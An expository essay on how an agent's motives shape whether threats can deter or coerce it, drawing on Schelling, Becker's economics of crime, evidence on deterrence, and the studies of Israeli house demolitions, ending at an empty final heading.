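# How an agent's motives affect whether it can be deterred, coerced or held hostage

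## How a threat works, and four kinds of motive

A threat is a declared intention to impose a harm if someone does not do as the threatener demands. Parents, employers, courts and kidnappers all make threats. Each threat has a target, the party whose conduct the threatener wants to change, and it works by endangering something the target cares about. A kidnapper who has taken a child gives the child's mother a great deal to fear, but gives nothing to fear to a stranger who cares only about themselves. An agent's motives therefore largely determine whether anyone can deter it, coerce it or hold something hostage against it, where an agent is a person, a group, a state or anything else that makes choices.

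Most of the vocabulary dates from the early Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling complained that American strategy had rested on deterrence for a dozen years, yet the scientific literature on it could not compare with that on Asian flu or smog. He wanted a theory of how one party changes another's choices by influencing its expectations, and he drew examples from gangsters and small children as well as nuclear powers. He developed these ideas further in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and most of the distinctions below come from its first two chapters.

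### Taking something, and making someone give it

Schelling's "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, separates brute force from coercion. A tank can cross a busy junction whatever the other drivers want. Someone in an ordinary car has to threaten a collision that would damage both vehicles. The threat works only if the other driver values his car and his limbs, sees the danger and can still brake, so it would fail against a vehicle with nobody in it.

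Coercion means getting one's way by threats. It can achieve things that force cannot, because it uses the target's own efforts. Schelling's example is the "come-along" hold in unarmed combat. A man disabled by a blow has to be carried to jail, but a hold that hurts only while he resists gets him to walk there. The target makes the final choice by its own values, so whether coercion works depends on those values. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), many military professionals dislike the idea that coercion needs the enemy's cooperation; in their view, one fights an enemy and does not bargain with him.

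In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling divides coercion into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence uses a threat to stop a target from doing something it has not yet done. A driver who parks across another car's path is deterring, since he need do nothing more and the other driver must decide whether to collide. Compellence, a term Schelling coined for want of a better word, uses a threat to make a target do something or stop something it has already begun. A landlord who shuts off the water and electricity to make a tenant leave is compelling. He avoids the fight that manhandling the tenant's family would start, and the discomfort mounts until the tenant leaves.

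Compellence is usually harder to arrange than deterrence. Someone making a deterrent threat sets it up and then waits, indefinitely if the threat works. Someone making a compellent threat often has to start hurting the target and continue until it acts, so they need a form of pressure that they can bear too. They also have to specify a deadline and how much the target must do. "Stop where you are" is clear enough, but "go back" leaves the distance open. *Credible Commitments*, a teaching text, illustrates the need for a deadline with Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations. When the Russians told him that they would provide information about nuclear weapons moving towards Cuba "in due course", he replied that he would wait until hell froze over. This was bad strategy because it left the Russians free to stall until the missiles were operational.

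A hostage is a person or thing that the target values and the threatener holds, so that harm to it can depend on what the target does. A rental deposit is a mild example, because the landlord holds the tenant's money and returns it if the flat is undamaged. Schelling writes that Caesar kept several hundred hostages from the tribes of Gaul he distrusted, which let him threaten the tribes without sending an army into the countryside. A threatener can also hold hostages without physically possessing them. Schelling describes the nuclear balance as a total exchange of hostages, in which each side can harm the other's women and children while they stay at home thousands of miles away. Hostages can guarantee promises as well as enforce demands. Schelling considers sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one leaves, as a guarantee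 against an American surprise attack.

Schelling uses the word "threat" more narrowly than the definition above. If a property owner tells a trespasser that he will call the police, Schelling considers this only a warning, because the owner would want to call them anyway. If the owner says he will shoot, that is a threat, because when the moment came he would presumably rather not. This difference affects whether the trespasser believes him. But the trespasser faces the same kind of choice in both cases, to leave or risk the harm, so the broader definition is more useful for comparing targets.

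### What a threat needs

To work, a threat needs five things: something the target values, power over that thing, credibility (the target believes the harm will follow if it refuses), assurance (the target believes the harm won't follow if it complies), and a demand that is less bad for the target than the harm it expects. If any of these is missing, a target that thinks clearly will refuse.

A threatener can easily misjudge how much a target cares about a harm, because what terrifies one person can leave another unmoved. When German aircraft bombed London in 1940, ordinary Londoners suffered pain and fear. For Churchill and his government, the bombs were a cause of inefficiency because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. Schelling thinks fear of a few casualties was never going to coerce Churchill's decisions. His point is more about levels of command than about Churchill's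 character, but it also applies to differences between individual targets.

Power over the thing threatened means being able to hurt it, which is easier than taking it. Nobody in the 1960s thought the Soviet Union could seize Chicago, but its ability to kill people and destroy buildings there was not in doubt.

A threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry it out if the target refuses. By then the threat has already failed, and carrying it out may gain the threatener nothing. In a film that Schelling mentions, a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The captive keeps quiet, and the mate points out that a man with a cut throat can't tell them anything, and that the captive knows it. Threateners can make their threats credible by making it impossible to back down, as when an army burns the bridge behind it,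 or by acquiring a reputation for being willing to carry out threats. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, an anarchist chemist carries explosives in his jacket, and the London police leave him alone because they are convinced that he would set them off.

It also helps to divide the threat into smaller ones. A man who might kick a dog takes a modest penalty for each step towards the dog more seriously than one enormous penalty for the kick. In Schelling's view, a large threat can still work if the target believes it, even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, as when the owner of a new car threatens to ram an old one.

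Assurance is the target's confidence that the harm will not follow if it complies, and threateners tend to neglect it. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies that a man who stops will not be shot. Schelling recalls trying to improve one child's behaviour by hinting vaguely that he would get angry, until another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already". Since he was angry regardless, the threat gave nobody a reason to behave. Assurance is easier to give when deterring, because each day that the target stays back and nobody shoots confirms the bargain. A demand that the target retreat one mile must also come with a reason to believe that a demand for a second mile won't follow.

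Finally, both sides must prefer some deal to the threat being carried out. If complying would be worse for the target than the harm it expects, it does better to refuse. Schelling observes that if each side's greatest pleasure were the other's pain, they would hurt each other and have nothing to bargain about.

### When the target gives in

Schelling states these requirements in words, but they can also be written as a simple expected-loss rule. Let p be the target's estimate of the chance that the harm follows if it refuses, and q its estimate of the chance that the harm follows even if it complies. For each party the threat would hurt, let h be the harm to that party and w the weight the target gives to that party's welfare. Let C be how bad the target considers complying, including any principle it would have to break.

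Refusing then has an expected cost of p times the sum of w × h over everyone the threat would hurt. Complying costs C, plus q times the same sum. Subtract one from the other, and the target yields when

(p − q) × Σ(w × h) > C

The inequality covers all five requirements. If the target doesn't value the thing, w is zero, and if the threatener has no power over it, h is zero. Credibility raises p, assurance lowers q, and a modest demand keeps C small. Because p and q are the target's own estimates, they are equal when the target never hears the threat or can't understand it, so the left side is zero.

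A small game in Schelling shows how much q matters. The target gets 5 if it is left alone and 4 if it complies and is not punished, so it loses 1 by complying. The threatener can take 4 from either result, and would prefer to do so even after the target complies. The target therefore gets 1 if it defies and 0 if it complies, so it defies. A heavier punishment would not help, because the target would suffer it either way. In the symbols above, p and q are both 1 and the left side is 0. If the threatener can bind itself not to punish after compliance, q drops to 0 and the left side rises to 4. This is more than the 1 the target loses by complying, so the target complies.

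The rule is rough. It assumes that the target treats a 40 per cent chance of a harm as exactly 40 per cent as bad as the harm. It leaves out the further threats that giving in may invite, unless the target counts those in C. It also leaves out the threatener's own calculation about whether the threat is worth making.

### Four kinds of agent

Different motives correspond to different values of w and C. Four simplified types, defined here for comparison, cover most cases. Schelling does not classify targets this way.

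A self-interested agent gives weight only to its own welfare, so its w is 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else. C is the welfare it would lose by complying.

A group-motivated agent cares about the welfare of a particular group, such as a family, a military unit or a nation, sometimes more than its own welfare. It cares little or not at all about outsiders.

An impartial altruist judges acts by how they affect everyone's welfare. It gives the same w to itself, its friends and people it will never meet. Its C includes any harm that complying would do to others.

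A constraint-keeping agent will not do certain kinds of act, such as killing an innocent person, even to prevent greater harm. It may care about other people as much as the altruist does, but when complying with a demand would break the constraint, C becomes so large that nothing on the left side can exceed it. Otherwise, C is an ordinary number and the agent weighs the threat as any other agent would. "Principled agent" covers both altruists and constraint-keepers, though the two can react to the same threat in opposite ways.

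An invented example compares the types. Suppose that p − q is 0.4 (say a 50 per cent chance of harm after refusal and 10 per cent after compliance) and that C, the loss from complying, is ordinarily 30. The threatener can choose among three harms: 100 to the agent, 60 to each of three members of its group, or 20 to each of twenty strangers. The group-motivated agent puts a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.5 on each member. The table shows the left side of the condition, so any agent with an ordinary C yields where the figure is above 30.

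| Agent | 100 to the agent | 60 to each of three group members | 20 to each of twenty strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 40: yields | 0: refuses | 0: refuses |
| Group-motivated | 8: refuses | 36: yields | 0: refuses |
| Impartial altruist | 40: yields | 72: yields | 160: yields |
| Constraint-keeping, if the demand breaks its constraint | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The 36, for instance, is 0.4 × 0.5 × 180, since three harms of 60 add up to 180.

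The altruist is the easiest of the four to move, since a harm of 4 to each of the twenty strangers would be enough. The group-motivated agent looks brave when the threat is against itself, because it would yield only to a harm above 375, nearly four times the harm in the first threat. But it yields when the three members are threatened. The constraint-keeper refuses however large the left side is, even with the altruist's weights and the altruist's 160. If the same agent faced a demand for money, with no constraint at stake and C back at 30, it would yield to all three threats, as the altruist does.

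Weak assurance makes a threat less effective. Suppose the target starts to suspect that the threatener may do the harm even if the target complies, so that q rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The difference then halves to 0.2, and so do all the figures. The self-interested and group-motivated agents now refuse every threat. The altruist refuses the threat against itself, at 20, but still yields to the other two, at 36 and 80.

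The table holds C at 30 for every agent, but what an agent loses by complying depends on its motives as much as what it loses by refusing does. Suppose the threatener demands an act that would do 200 worth of harm to outsiders and none to the agent. C is then 200 for the altruist, which refuses all three threats because the largest comes to only 160. C is zero for the self-interested agent, so the threat against itself, still worth 40, succeeds. No type is therefore always the easiest or hardest to coerce, because that depends on what the threatener can hurt and what it demands.

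### Mixed and hidden motives

Real agents mix these motives. The same woman may pay a parking fine out of self-interest, hand over her savings to protect her son, and refuse to give false evidence against a neighbour whatever anyone threatens. Her weights can shift with the size of the harm and with who is watching, and a constraint that holds against a moderate threat may fail under a severe one. Some people object to weighing certain values against money at all (psychologists call these sacred values), and a single number for C represents such values poorly.

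A threatener also can't observe the weights directly. Schelling imagines a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court as a hostage but can't convince the enemy that he doesn't dislike her. If he does dislike her, w is close to zero and holding her guarantees nothing. A woman in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure* has the reverse problem, because she would be safer if nobody knew she was a prisoner's sister. When she comes to plead for her brother's life, Angelo, who has power over him, learns that she cares. Angelo had no use for torturing the brother before, but now he can threaten to do it unless she sleeps with him.

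An agent can refuse a threat and still be rational. For Schelling, winning a conflict means "gaining relative to one's own value system", and all four agents in the table do that. Each compares what happens if it complies with what happens if it refuses, and chooses the one it prefers. The self-interested agent that ignores a threat to twenty strangers may be callous, but it hasn't reasoned badly.

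People also deliberately make themselves harder to threaten, and Schelling's examples work on different parts of the condition. The secret ballot stops a voter from proving how he voted. Punishment then can't depend on his actual vote, so p and q are equal and intimidation is pointless. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. The law could help the victims, harsh as it looks, because it made complying worse for them and so made the pirates more likely to go elsewhere. A person who expects extortion can have his assets legally tied up, so that he couldn't pay even if he wanted to. Schelling also suggests, from a second-hand account, that patients in mental hospitals cultivate a careless attitude to their own injury, which weakens the staff's threats and lets the patients make threats of their own.

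Threats fail against some targets because those targets cannot hear, understand or control themselves. Small children are the usual example. It can be hard to tell such a target from one that understands the threat and refuses to give way. Schelling counts Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, among the doubtful cases. British and American diplomats warned him that his oil policy would bring ruin, and apparently could not tell whether he understood. The evidence offered is that he wore pyjamas and reportedly wept, which is equally consistent with his not understanding the threat and with his understanding it but seeing an advantage in hiding that.

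## Punishment and the self-interested agent

The self-interested agent is the simplest of the four types to model, because only its own gains and losses count. The standard account of how it responds to punishment comes from economics. *Crime and Punishment* (Gary Becker, 1968) proposed that a person commits an offence when he expects more satisfaction from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker thought criminals could have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses, whereas other theories explained crime by skull types, upbringing or disenchantment with society.

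### Becker's model

Becker writes the expected utility of an offence (the satisfaction it brings on average) as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is what the offender gets from the offence, including any thrill, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the satisfaction that money brings. If satisfaction is proportional to money and the alternative is to gain nothing, the offence is worth committing whenever Y is greater than p × f. This is a special case of the previous section's condition for yielding to a threat, in which C, the gain the agent forgoes by obeying, equals Y, and q is zero because we assume courts never punish the innocent.

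Suppose a trader with £10,000 is deciding whether to sell untaxed cigarettes. One government catches every seller and fines each £1,000. Another catches one seller in ten and fines each seller it catches £10,000. The expected penalty is £1,000 under both governments, so a trader who is indifferent to risk makes the same choice under either. He sells if he would make £1,200 before any fine, but not if he would make £800.

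Other traders do distinguish between the two countries. A risk-averse trader dislikes gambles even at fair odds, and a risk-seeking trader likes them. In this invented case, satisfaction is the square root of wealth for the risk-averse trader and the square of wealth for the risk-seeking one.

| Trader | £1,200 gain, certain £1,000 fine | £1,200 gain, one-in-ten £10,000 fine | £800 gain, certain £1,000 fine | £800 gain, one-in-ten £10,000 fine |
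|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | sells | sells | refrains | refrains |
| Risk-averse | sells | refrains | refrains | refrains |
| Risk-seeking | sells | sells | refrains | sells |

The risk-averse trader gets a satisfaction of 100 from staying honest. With a £1,200 gain and a certain fine, he would end up with £10,200, whose square root is about 101, so he sells. With the unlikely fine, his expected satisfaction is 0.9 × √11,200 + 0.1 × √1,200, or about 98.7, so he refrains. When the gain is £800, the certain fine deters the risk-seeking trader, but a one-in-ten chance of losing nearly everything does not.

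Becker shows that, in general, raising the probability of punishment deters risk-seekers more than raising its severity by the same percentage, and that the reverse holds for the risk-averse. Judges had long believed that the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity. Becker concluded that if they were right, offenders must on balance be risk-seekers.

Offenders' attitude to risk matters for policy because catching people is expensive. If offenders were risk-averse or indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in the model would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few very severely. Becker observes that English-speaking countries tended towards this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, with harsh sentences and little chance of capture. One drawback he mentions is that judges and juries may become unwilling to convict, which further lowers p, the probability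 of conviction.

### Certainty and severity in practice

Becker supported his conclusion with two analyses of seven serious crimes across American states, which found that the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. Such comparisons are weak evidence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out in *Deterrence* (2017) that crime rates also affect punishment, so early studies could not separate cause from effect. Those studies also did not distinguish deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents crime by locking up people who would otherwise commit it.

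Nagin considers five later studies of imprisonment convincing. Only one found a substantial effect, and it tested short jail stays. David Weisburd and colleagues ran a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. An imminent threat of jail worked well even when the stay would be short, a result they called "the miracle of the cells". Jail was nearly certain for people who didn't pay, but the threat also depended on their finding jail unpleasant.

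The other four examined longer or harsher sentences:

- Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which imposes 25 years or more for a third serious offence. They compared people who had two qualifying convictions with people who had one and had stood trial for a second, but whom the court had convicted of something else. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among those with two. Their cost-benefit analysis suggested that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crime was worth.
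- Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig studied Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, which threatened felons who used guns with much longer federal sentences. They compared adult with juvenile homicide arrests, and Richmond with cities on similar earlier trends, and found no apparent deterrent effect.
- David Lee and Justin McCrary looked in Florida's crime records for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when the adult courts take over. The drop was tiny and nowhere near statistically significant.
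- Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young men, whose own estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority. She found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

There is some contrary evidence. *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation* (1998) examined a California law that added years to sentences for certain crimes. Those offenders would have gone to prison anyway, so any immediate fall in crime had to come from deterrence. Within a year, the crimes covered had fallen by more than 10 per cent relative to similar ones. Nagin does not include this study among his five. But a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving reproduced a range of studies on imprisonment and concluded that they mostly showed little deterrence at the level of punishment already in place.

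The evidence that police deter crime is stronger. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, changed less. Modern studies cited by Nagin also use abrupt changes in policing. Crime around the Mall in Washington fell when terrorism alerts increased the number of officers there, by about half according to anecdotal reports. In a randomised experiment, Lawrence Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime spots, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Seven of nine evaluations of such patrols found significant reductions in crime, with no sign that much of it had moved nearby.

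*The Effect of Police on Crime* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2013) estimates that in American cities between 1960 and 2010, a 10 per cent increase in police went with a fall of about 5 per cent in crime, weighted by the harm each crime does. Some of that fall may come from locking offenders up rather than deterring them. Their review of the wider literature, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of decent, lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. An overview by Tyler (2025) finds that people's estimates of the risk of punishment often, but not always, affect how much they break rules.

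Nagin's conclusion is narrower than the old slogan about certainty. The evidence concerns the chance of being caught, and is almost no help in judging whether making prison automatic after arrest would deter anyone. He thinks patrols work mainly because a nearby officer makes an offence look too risky to attempt. The sentencing studies mostly measure what happens when an already serious penalty gets worse, so they don't show that prison has no deterrent effect. Abolishing the penalty could have a much larger effect.

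Becker's risk-seeking offender is one possible explanation for these results. Another is that people who are arrested can lose their jobs and the respect of friends and family before any sentence begins. If most of the loss comes at that stage, raising the chance of arrest raises the expected loss much more than lengthening the sentence does. Moral beliefs also affect whether people respond to penalties, and no study of real offenders has purely self-interested subjects.

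### Where penalties stop working

A penalty can fail even against a purely self-interested agent. The limits below are deductions from the model, and the evidence bears on only some of them.

An agent with nothing left to lose has a small h, however severe the official penalty. A £10,000 fine takes at most £200 from someone who owns £200. Prison still threatens his freedom, but Becker notes that the same sentence generally costs more to people who could earn more outside. Similarly, if a robber already faces the maximum penalty, killing the only witness adds nothing to his punishment and may reduce his chance of capture. The penalty for robbery therefore has to be below the maximum if the threat of further punishment is to deter him from killing.

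Someone who expects to die or be ruined anyway may still have plenty to lose, but obeying won't save what they have, so q is high in the yielding condition. Consider a company with assets of £1 million and debts of £3 million. Its owners have already lost their stake, so a £2 million fine for fraud costs them nothing as long as they aren't personally liable. If the fraud has a one-in-ten chance of rescuing the company, it is worth trying. The prospect of prison could still deter the directors, because they can be jailed whether or not the company is solvent.

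When the agent believes nobody can catch it, p is zero and the size of the penalty doesn't matter. The American National Institute of Justice, summarising Nagin's earlier work, states that even draconian punishments don't deter criminals who think they are unlikely to be caught. The institute also quotes the National Academy of Sciences, which judged that research on the death penalty, the most severe punishment, does not show whether executions raise, lower or have no effect on homicide rates.

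Impatience particularly reduces the effect of long sentences. If an agent gives each year 30 per cent less weight than the year before, five years in prison count about 2.8 times as much as the first year alone, and ten years count 3.2 times as much. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten therefore adds only 17 per cent to the threat, compared with 77 per cent for an agent that discounts by 5 per cent a year. If the trial delays prison by two years, the impatient agent gives the whole sentence about half as much weight. This would help to explain why short, immediate jail terms worked on people with unpaid fines while longer sentences for gun crime did not. But delay doesn't weaken every penalty, because, as Nagin points out, someone dreading prison may prefer to get it over with.

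Finally, the gain may outweigh any feasible penalty. If the worst punishment is as bad for the agent as losing £2 million, and the chance of conviction is one in ten, any offence that pays more than £200,000 is worthwhile for a risk-neutral agent. An army officer planning a coup is an extreme case, because he will command the police and the courts if he succeeds. He can be punished only if he fails, so he may risk a very severe penalty if he thinks success is likely.

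In these cases the authorities can try to raise the chance of capture, take away the proceeds or give the agent something to lose. Otherwise they must stop it physically, which Schelling called brute force. Prison does this while it lasts, but it becomes less worthwhile as prisoners age. Nagin cites figures in which released American prisoners aged 40 or over were 56 per cent less likely to be rearrested for a violent crime within three years than those aged 24 or under.

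### Hostages given voluntarily

A self-interested agent also has trouble making credible promises, because others know it will break its word if that benefits it. It can solve this by handing over a hostage, such as a tenant's deposit. The economist Oliver Williamson studied such arrangements in his article *Credible Commitments* (1983), which is unrelated to the teaching text of the same name.

Suppose a manufacturer wants payment in advance and could gain 40 by keeping the money and delivering nothing. The buyer refuses to pay, so the manufacturer deposits a bond worth 50 to itself, which it forfeits if it fails to deliver. Cheating would now leave it 10 worse off, so the buyer can trust it to deliver without believing it is honest. If the buyer had only a 50% chance of proving the breach and collecting the bond, the bond would have to be worth more than 80 to deter cheating.

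The bond can also compensate the buyer if the deal goes wrong, and it helps to identify reliable partners. A manufacturer that is 95 per cent sure it can deliver expects to lose 2.5 by posting a bond of 50, whereas one planning to cheat expects to lose all of it. But the buyer may be self-interested too, and could invent a breach to keep the bond. An object that is precious to its owner and worthless to anyone else, such as a family's photograph album, removes that temptation, but it would not compensate the buyer for a real breach. The parties can also exchange hostages or leave the bond with a third party.

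Williamson contrasts credible commitments with credible threats. Both usually involve investments that are specialised and hard to reverse. Partners make commitments reciprocally to protect a relationship, while a rival makes a threat on its own to gain an advantage. A hostage given voluntarily works through the fear of loss, as a kidnapper's does, but the agent chooses to expose itself to that loss because it gains from being believed.

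### Easy to control and easy to corrupt

The self-interested agent is the easiest of the four types to control for anyone with power over its body, freedom or money. The controller doesn't need to know whom it loves or what it believes, and the agent will consider any demand if the terms are good enough. It won't sacrifice itself for a cause, and it will post a bond when doing so benefits it. It ignores some threats that move other agents, including threats to harm its relatives, but a controller who can punish the agent directly rarely needs those.

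The same traits make a self-interested agent the easiest to corrupt. Imagine a bank clerk who knows the code to the vault and gives no weight to the losses of the bank's customers. If he helps thieves, he faces a 30 per cent chance of a punishment that he rates at 100, so the bank's threat is worth 30. The thieves can buy the code with a bribe worth 35. They can also get it without paying, by threatening him with a harm that he rates at 80 and thinks is 50 per cent likely. That threat is worth 40, so it outweighs the bank's, provided he trusts the thieves to leave him alone if he helps.

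If the bank doubles his chance of being caught, its threat rises to 60, which outweighs the thieves' bribe or their threat alone, but not the combined 75. The bank therefore has to outweigh whatever combination of bribes and threats an outsider can make, and it may not know how large that is. The thieves have a similar problem once they have bribed him. If the police offer him immunity and a reward worth more than the thieves' money and threats combined, he will give evidence against them.

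## Threats against relatives, comrades and communities

Someone ready to die for a group has already accepted the heaviest penalty a court or an army can impose on him. A suicide attacker is the clearest case, because he will be dead before anyone can punish him if his attack succeeds, and a threat to kill him adds nothing to what he already expects. But a threatener can still harm any parents, children, comrades or cause he leaves behind, and the threat of that harm can influence him if he cares what happens to them after his death.

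The same loyalty can also make him harder to deter. Suppose a man gives each of his five relatives a weight of 0.5, and losing the family house would harm each of them by 40 units. If his attack raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points, the threat counts for 0.4 × 0.5 × 200, or 40, in his decision. He also cares about his nation and thinks the attack would help it. He would give up that benefit by staying at home, so it is part of C, the cost of complying. He stays at home if he rates the benefit at 30, but attacks if he rates it at 60. The threatener therefore needs to know which people the man is devoted to and how much he thinks the attack would help them.

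### What moves suicide attackers

Researchers disagree about whether suicide attackers can be deterred. In *Dying to Win* (2005), the political scientist Robert Pape describes many attackers as "not deterred by fear of punishment or of anything else". He argues that organisations use suicide attacks to force democracies to withdraw troops from land the organisations regard as their own, and that they keep doing so because it has often worked. On this account, the attacker dies for a national community. In *Deterring Terrorism* (2005), Trager and Zagorcheva used Pape's data to count 41 suicide attacks in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 between 2000 and 2003.

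The economist Eli Berman puts more weight on organisation. In *Radical, Religious, and Violent* (2009), he argues that a militant group's great weakness is defection, since one member who sells its plans can ruin an attack. Religious communities are good at keeping out potential defectors when they provide schools, clinics and mutual aid and require years of demanding observance in return. His argument better explains which groups can mount such attacks than why a particular man volunteers.

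Abrahms (2008) argues that people join militant groups and stay in them largely for the company of their comrades, and doubts that political goals explain much. In *No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing*, Fallah (2023) lists grievance, revenge and the glory attached to martyrdom as motives, though he calls his evidence on motives only suggestive.

Which threats could work depends on what motivates the attacker. A threat has to endanger the national cause if Pape is right, or the attacker's circle of comrades if Abrahms is right. If the motive is revenge, destroying a dead attacker's family home may give his brother a reason to attack too. If the attacker treats the cause as a sacred value, he may refuse to weigh his relatives against it.

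### House demolitions in the second intifada

Israel has tried threatening attackers' families on a large scale. During the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, suicide attacks killed 515 people in just under five years. The army couldn't punish dead attackers, so from October 2001 it demolished or sealed their homes and the homes of people it suspected of committing or helping to organise violence. The aim was to deter attackers who would give up their own lives but cared about their relatives' future.

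The army also demolished houses because of where they stood, for instance near the Egyptian border or beside a road that settlers used. It did not claim that the residents had done anything. In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) compared the effects of these "precautionary" demolitions with those of "punitive" ones.

B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, supplied the date, place and size of each demolition and the number of residents. Israeli Security Agency reports gave the home town and attack date of 150 suicide attackers. The economists counted the attackers from each of 16 districts in each of 63 months. They then used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events, to test whether demolitions in a district predicted the number of attackers from it the following month.

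Violent districts produce more attackers and suffer more demolitions, so a simple comparison between districts would make demolitions seem to increase attacks. The economists therefore compared each district with itself over time. They removed year-to-year changes that affected every district, and in some versions also allowed for unemployment, schooling, Palestinian deaths and curfews.

| | Punitive demolitions | Precautionary demolitions |
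|---|---|---|
| Houses in the data | 628 | 1,172 (2004 and 2005 only) |
| Reason for demolition | A resident's suspected or proven violence | The location of the house |
| Change in attackers the next month, per house | about 6 per cent fewer | about 5 per cent more |
| Change for a typical rise in demolitions (one standard deviation) | 11.7 per cent fewer, for about 2 extra houses | 48.7 per cent more, for about 8 extra houses |

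Per house demolished, the two effects are about the same size but opposite in direction. The 48.7 per cent figure is much larger because precautionary demolitions came in larger batches.

The fall in attacks after punitive demolitions was significant for only one month and then shrank towards zero, and demolitions in other districts of the same region had no detectable effect. This pattern is odd if deterrence caused the fall, because the army applied the policy everywhere and kept applying it. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may respond mainly to nearby, recent events. They also cite research in which humiliation made people passive. If that explains the fall, the demolitions reduced attacks through humiliation rather than deterrence.

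Relatives may also have stopped some attacks. Israeli officials cite cases in which families hoping to save their houses contacted the army about a son whom militants had recruited. The threat can work this way even if the attacker doesn't care about the house, as long as his parents do and know what he is planning.

The evidence that precautionary demolitions backfired is weaker than the 48.7 per cent figure makes it seem. The effect is statistically significant only in the district-level analysis, and only when the economists leave out Rafah, a town on the Egyptian border that accounts for about half of these demolitions. They call Rafah an outlier, but a backlash should have been strongest there, and only one of the 150 attackers in the whole uprising came from the town. The estimate also rests on two years with just 28 suicide attackers. *When Deterrence Backfires*, a study of Palestinian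 opinion, does support the explanation for a backlash. It finds that precautionary demolitions made political views more radical, that punitive ones left them unchanged, and that the radicalisation led to more attacks.

Fallah reanalysed the same data and rejects the finding that punitive demolitions deterred anyone. His main objection is that a control for the whole of 2002 can't separate the effect of demolitions from that of arrests. After the army entered the main West Bank cities in late March, arrests rose from an average of 180 a month to 485. Suicide attacks fell from 14 at the end of March to 3 in July, and the number of demolitions climbed steeply later in the year. A fall in attacks caused by the arrests may therefore have been wrongly attributed to demolitions.

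When Fallah controls for each month instead of each year, the estimated effect in one version falls to about 2 per cent per house, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In another version, which also controls for arrests and current curfews, the estimate almost exactly matches the original economists' figure for a similar model, but its margin of error is more than twice as wide. His results remove much of the reason to believe that demolitions reduced attacks, but they don't establish the zero effect that his title implies. Arrests were associated with fewer attacks after May 2002, though more likely because the people arrested could no longer attack than because arrests deterred anyone.

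Accounts also differ on what the army itself concluded. It stopped punitive demolitions in 2005 on the advice of a military committee. According to Fallah, the committee had concluded that demolitions did not deter. Udi Shani, the general who led the committee, told The New Republic that it had never made such a finding. He said that most of the professionals favoured continuing, and that the committee opposed the policy for reasons that included public relations and moral concerns.

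Whether such punishment works and whether it is permissible are separate questions. The 628 houses were home to 4,073 people. Almost half of the suspects were already dead when the army arrived, so their families bore the loss. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids punishing people for offences they did not personally commit, and it doesn't exempt punishments that deter. Article 53 allows an occupying power to destroy property only where military operations make this absolutely necessary. Israel's Supreme Court has accepted deterrence as a military necessity, so by its reasoning a policy that deterred nobody would lose that justification. People who think it wrong to punish a child for her brother's crime could still object even if the policy were proven to prevent attacks. The army resumed the practice in 2014, and Fallah counts 116 homes demolished or sealed since then.

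### When collective punishment works and when it backfires

Punishing a whole community can lead its members to police one another. They often know things that soldiers don't, such as who has bought explosives or stopped sleeping at home, and they can argue with a would-be attacker or hide his weapons. But they will take the trouble and risk only if stopping him protects them.

In an invented village, a household learns that its neighbours plan to ambush a convoy. It values its house at 100. It can prevent the ambush, but doing so carries a risk from the rebels that it counts as a loss of 20. If soldiers burn the house with a 60 per cent chance after an ambush and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, preventing the ambush saves an expected 50, so it is worth the risk. If soldiers burn houses along the road with a 60 per cent chance whatever happens, preventing the ambush saves nothing. If the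 rebels can also protect half of what their supporters own, joining them cuts the household's expected loss from 60 to 30, so it does better by joining than by staying innocent.

Threats against a group lead to policing rather than backlash when the harm depends on the group's conduct. In the symbols used earlier, this dependence is the gap between p and q, with both now referring to what the group does. Soldiers who can't tell which village the ambushers came from will narrow the gap even if they mean to punish only the guilty village. Punitive demolition needed accurate intelligence and control of the area for the same reason.

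A wide gap is not always enough. In a village of fifty households, each household may leave the risk to the others, and most may not know about the plan. Families and small clans are better placed to police their members. Conditional punishment can also make people angry enough to accept further losses. Trager and Zagorcheva mention threats to militants' families and communities only in a footnote, where they warn that such threats have a significant chance of rallying support for the militants.

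Militants sometimes want their own community to suffer. The political scientists Kydd and Walter describe a strategy of provocation, in which a group attacks to draw an indiscriminate response that turns moderates into supporters. Threatening such a group with collective punishment gives it a reason to attack.

Evidence from other wars mostly fits the condition. Benmelech and colleagues cite research which found that coalition killings of civilians in Iraq led to more violence, and that American bombing in Vietnam had similar results. The important exception is a study they also cite, in which the political scientist Jason Lyall found that indiscriminate Russian violence in Chechnya reduced insurgents' attacks. But violence can physically disrupt an insurgency even when it gives nobody a reason to obey, so a fall in attacks doesn't prove that the threat worked.

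### Holding a cause hostage

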